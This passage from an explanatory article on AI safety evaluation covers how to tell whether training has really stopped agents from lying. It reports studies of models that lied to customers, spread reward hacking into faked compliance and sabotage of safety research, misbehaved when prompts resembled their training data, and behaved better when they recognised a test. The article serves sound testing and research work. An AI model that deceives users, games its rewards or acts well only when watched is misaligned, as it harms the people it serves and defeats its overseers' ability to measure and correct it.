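| Fine-tuning on the best runs, scored by a judge of lies | 47% | 45% | −2 (−11 to 6) |
| DPO, scored by a judge of lies | 47% | 46% | −1 (−10 to 7) |

Only the fine-tuning in the first row clearly lowered the rate. None of the five methods that trained the model towards the company's interests clearly raised it. With ten comparisons, one may look significant by luck. A rough calculation from the published interval gives about a 0.4% probability of so large a change by chance, or 4% after allowing for the ten comparisons, so the effect is probably real. But the fine-tuned model still lied to customers in 40% of cases. The other methods may have failed because the training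 was small in scale. The GRPO run, for example, lasted only 50 steps.

Testers should record how many lies succeed as well as how many the agent tells, because a count of lies can miss a change in how often they work. A lie succeeded if the customer didn't detect it and, in most kinds of case, also went without what they were owed. After fine-tuning on runs scored by the judge of lies, the share of lies that succeeded in the control conversations rose from 41% to about 76%. This happened whether the training favoured honesty or the company, so the direction of the reward probably didn't cause it. Under the incentive, the model lied about as often as before.

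### Why a habit can outlast its reward

Removing the incentive to lie does not by itself train a model to stop lying. Suppose a model lies in three answers out of four, and a new scoring rule gives lies and true answers the same reward of 1. Under GRPO, every answer's reward then equals its group's average, so the rule does not push the model to change, and it may go on lying 75% of the time. If each lie earned 0.9 instead, the average for a group of three lies and one true answer would be 0.925. The true answer would score 0.075 above the average and each lie 0.025 below it, so training would start to make true answers more likely.

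*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the same stalling in training that rewards hacking. Once every answer in a group uses the hack, they all earn nearly the same reward and the model stops changing. MONA did undo an existing habit of blocking a camera, but in that experiment each unnecessary move slightly reduced the agent's reward. Developers who remove an incentive partway through training may need to add a similar penalty, or start again from a version of the model that never learned the habit.

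### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

A learned habit may also affect behaviour that training never rewarded. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Jose and Stastny recount that the models faked compliance with their training, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

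The most reliable remedy Anthropic tried was telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked, but the misbehaviour did not spread. One explanation is that a model with permission can learn to hack without learning to act like an assistant that breaks rules. The method limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't remove the incentive to hack.

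Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. They then looked for misbehaviour in simulated conversations and in two office scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone and one where it could frame a colleague.

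Only the models that learned to hack became more misaligned. When the training prompt described hacking as aligned behaviour in this case, the models hacked but scored about as well on misbehaviour tests as models that had not learned to hack.

They also tried to give the model this permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's statements about its values may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

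Other attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results, and nobody can yet predict when reward hacking will spread. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with open models of several sizes at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* sums up their results as consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment, which varied between models and runs. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts, but they agree that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this result.

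### Habits that appear only in familiar surroundings

A model can also pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmless conversations and code with hidden security flaws. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when told to format their answers to the same questions as Python strings, models trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

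Later training on good examples did not reliably remove learned misbehaviour. Models first trained on insecure code could still misbehave when a prompt resembled code, even after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations. Models trained with inoculation prompts could also misbehave when given instructions worded like the training prompt, even when those instructions meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written reasoning, reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

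These models learned by imitating examples, so the results may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. The results are still a good reason to also test the agent in the setting where it learned the habit. For the coding agent in the first example, testers would use the original tools, log formats and instructions as well as new ones. A test with none of the original materials could find a low rate of the behaviour because nothing in the test triggers it.

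### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may behave well because it has noticed a test. Suppose an agent never lies when it recognises a test and lies 30% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, the tester measures a lying rate of 24%. If further training teaches it to recognise 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 6%, even though the agent lies to real users as often as before.

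This problem makes it hard to evaluate anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from covertly breaking rules or hiding what they have done. A model might learn to stop doing these things, or it might learn to recognise scenarios about covert behaviour and avoid it only in those. Either would reduce the number of covert actions in the tests.

Models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of such evaluations, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research. Training that has nothing to do with honesty may add to the problem. As training to improve their abilities went on, OpenAI's o3 and later models reasoned more about how tasks were graded or supervised, in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment. A difference in a model's results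 before and after training may therefore reflect changes in both honesty and awareness.

A tester can search the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases in 1,680 transcripts, and in 10 of the 11 the agent did not take the shortcut. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measured how often a preview version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 mentioned testing without being asked. The model did not often express conviction that it was in a safety evaluation, but it was more certain in tasks about safety research and when it worked without written reasoning. Such counts give only a lower limit on how often agents suspect a test, because an agent can suspect one without writing it down.

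Changing what the agent believes may reveal more than reading what it writes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, but nobody could tell until the coin was somewhere else. The paper uses synthetic documents to give models contrasting beliefs and measure whether they seek reward. For example, a tester could train one copy of an agent to believe that graders check the logs and another to believe that they read only the final report. If only the second copy lied, its honesty elsewhere would depend on what it expected graders to notice. But the experiment by Jose and Stastny shows that training on documents can change what a model says without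 changing its later behaviour as intended, so finding no difference between the copies would prove little.

### What a lower rate can mean

An agent may also lie less because it has become worse at lying, or less capable overall. One way to check is to instruct it to deceive in a harmless simulation. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to get an AI reviewer to approve flawed proposals. Instructing the agents to deceive raised the approval rate by an average of 31.2 points across three kinds of review. Part of that increase may have occurred because the instructed agents could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

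In KnownLieBench, instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to deceive raised its rate of lying to a distrustful customer from 9.4% under the incentive to 87.5%, so the lower rate was not due to inability. GPT-5.5 told no lies even when instructed, so it is unclear whether it was unable to lie or unwilling.

An honest agent will fail at tasks that only a dishonest one can complete, so testers should measure its ability on tasks it can finish honestly. In the cloud-budget task, for example, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished when the official procedure was blocked.

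The tests in the table distinguish between the main explanations for a lower rate. If the rate stays low in every test, training has probably removed the behaviour, at least in situations like those tested.

| Possible reason for a lower rate | Further test | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had nothing to gain in the test | Make the behaviour profitable again, in surroundings like those of training | The rate rises with the profit |
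| The agent hides the behaviour better | Compare its reports with logs and final outcomes, using checks that played no part in training | The new checks find cases that the old ones missed |
| The agent recognises the test | Keep the incentive fixed and make the task look less like a test | The rate rises as the signs of a test disappear |
| The agent has lost the ability | Instruct it to deceive in a simulation, and measure its work on tasks it can finish honestly | It tries to deceive and fails, or its honest work has also got worse |
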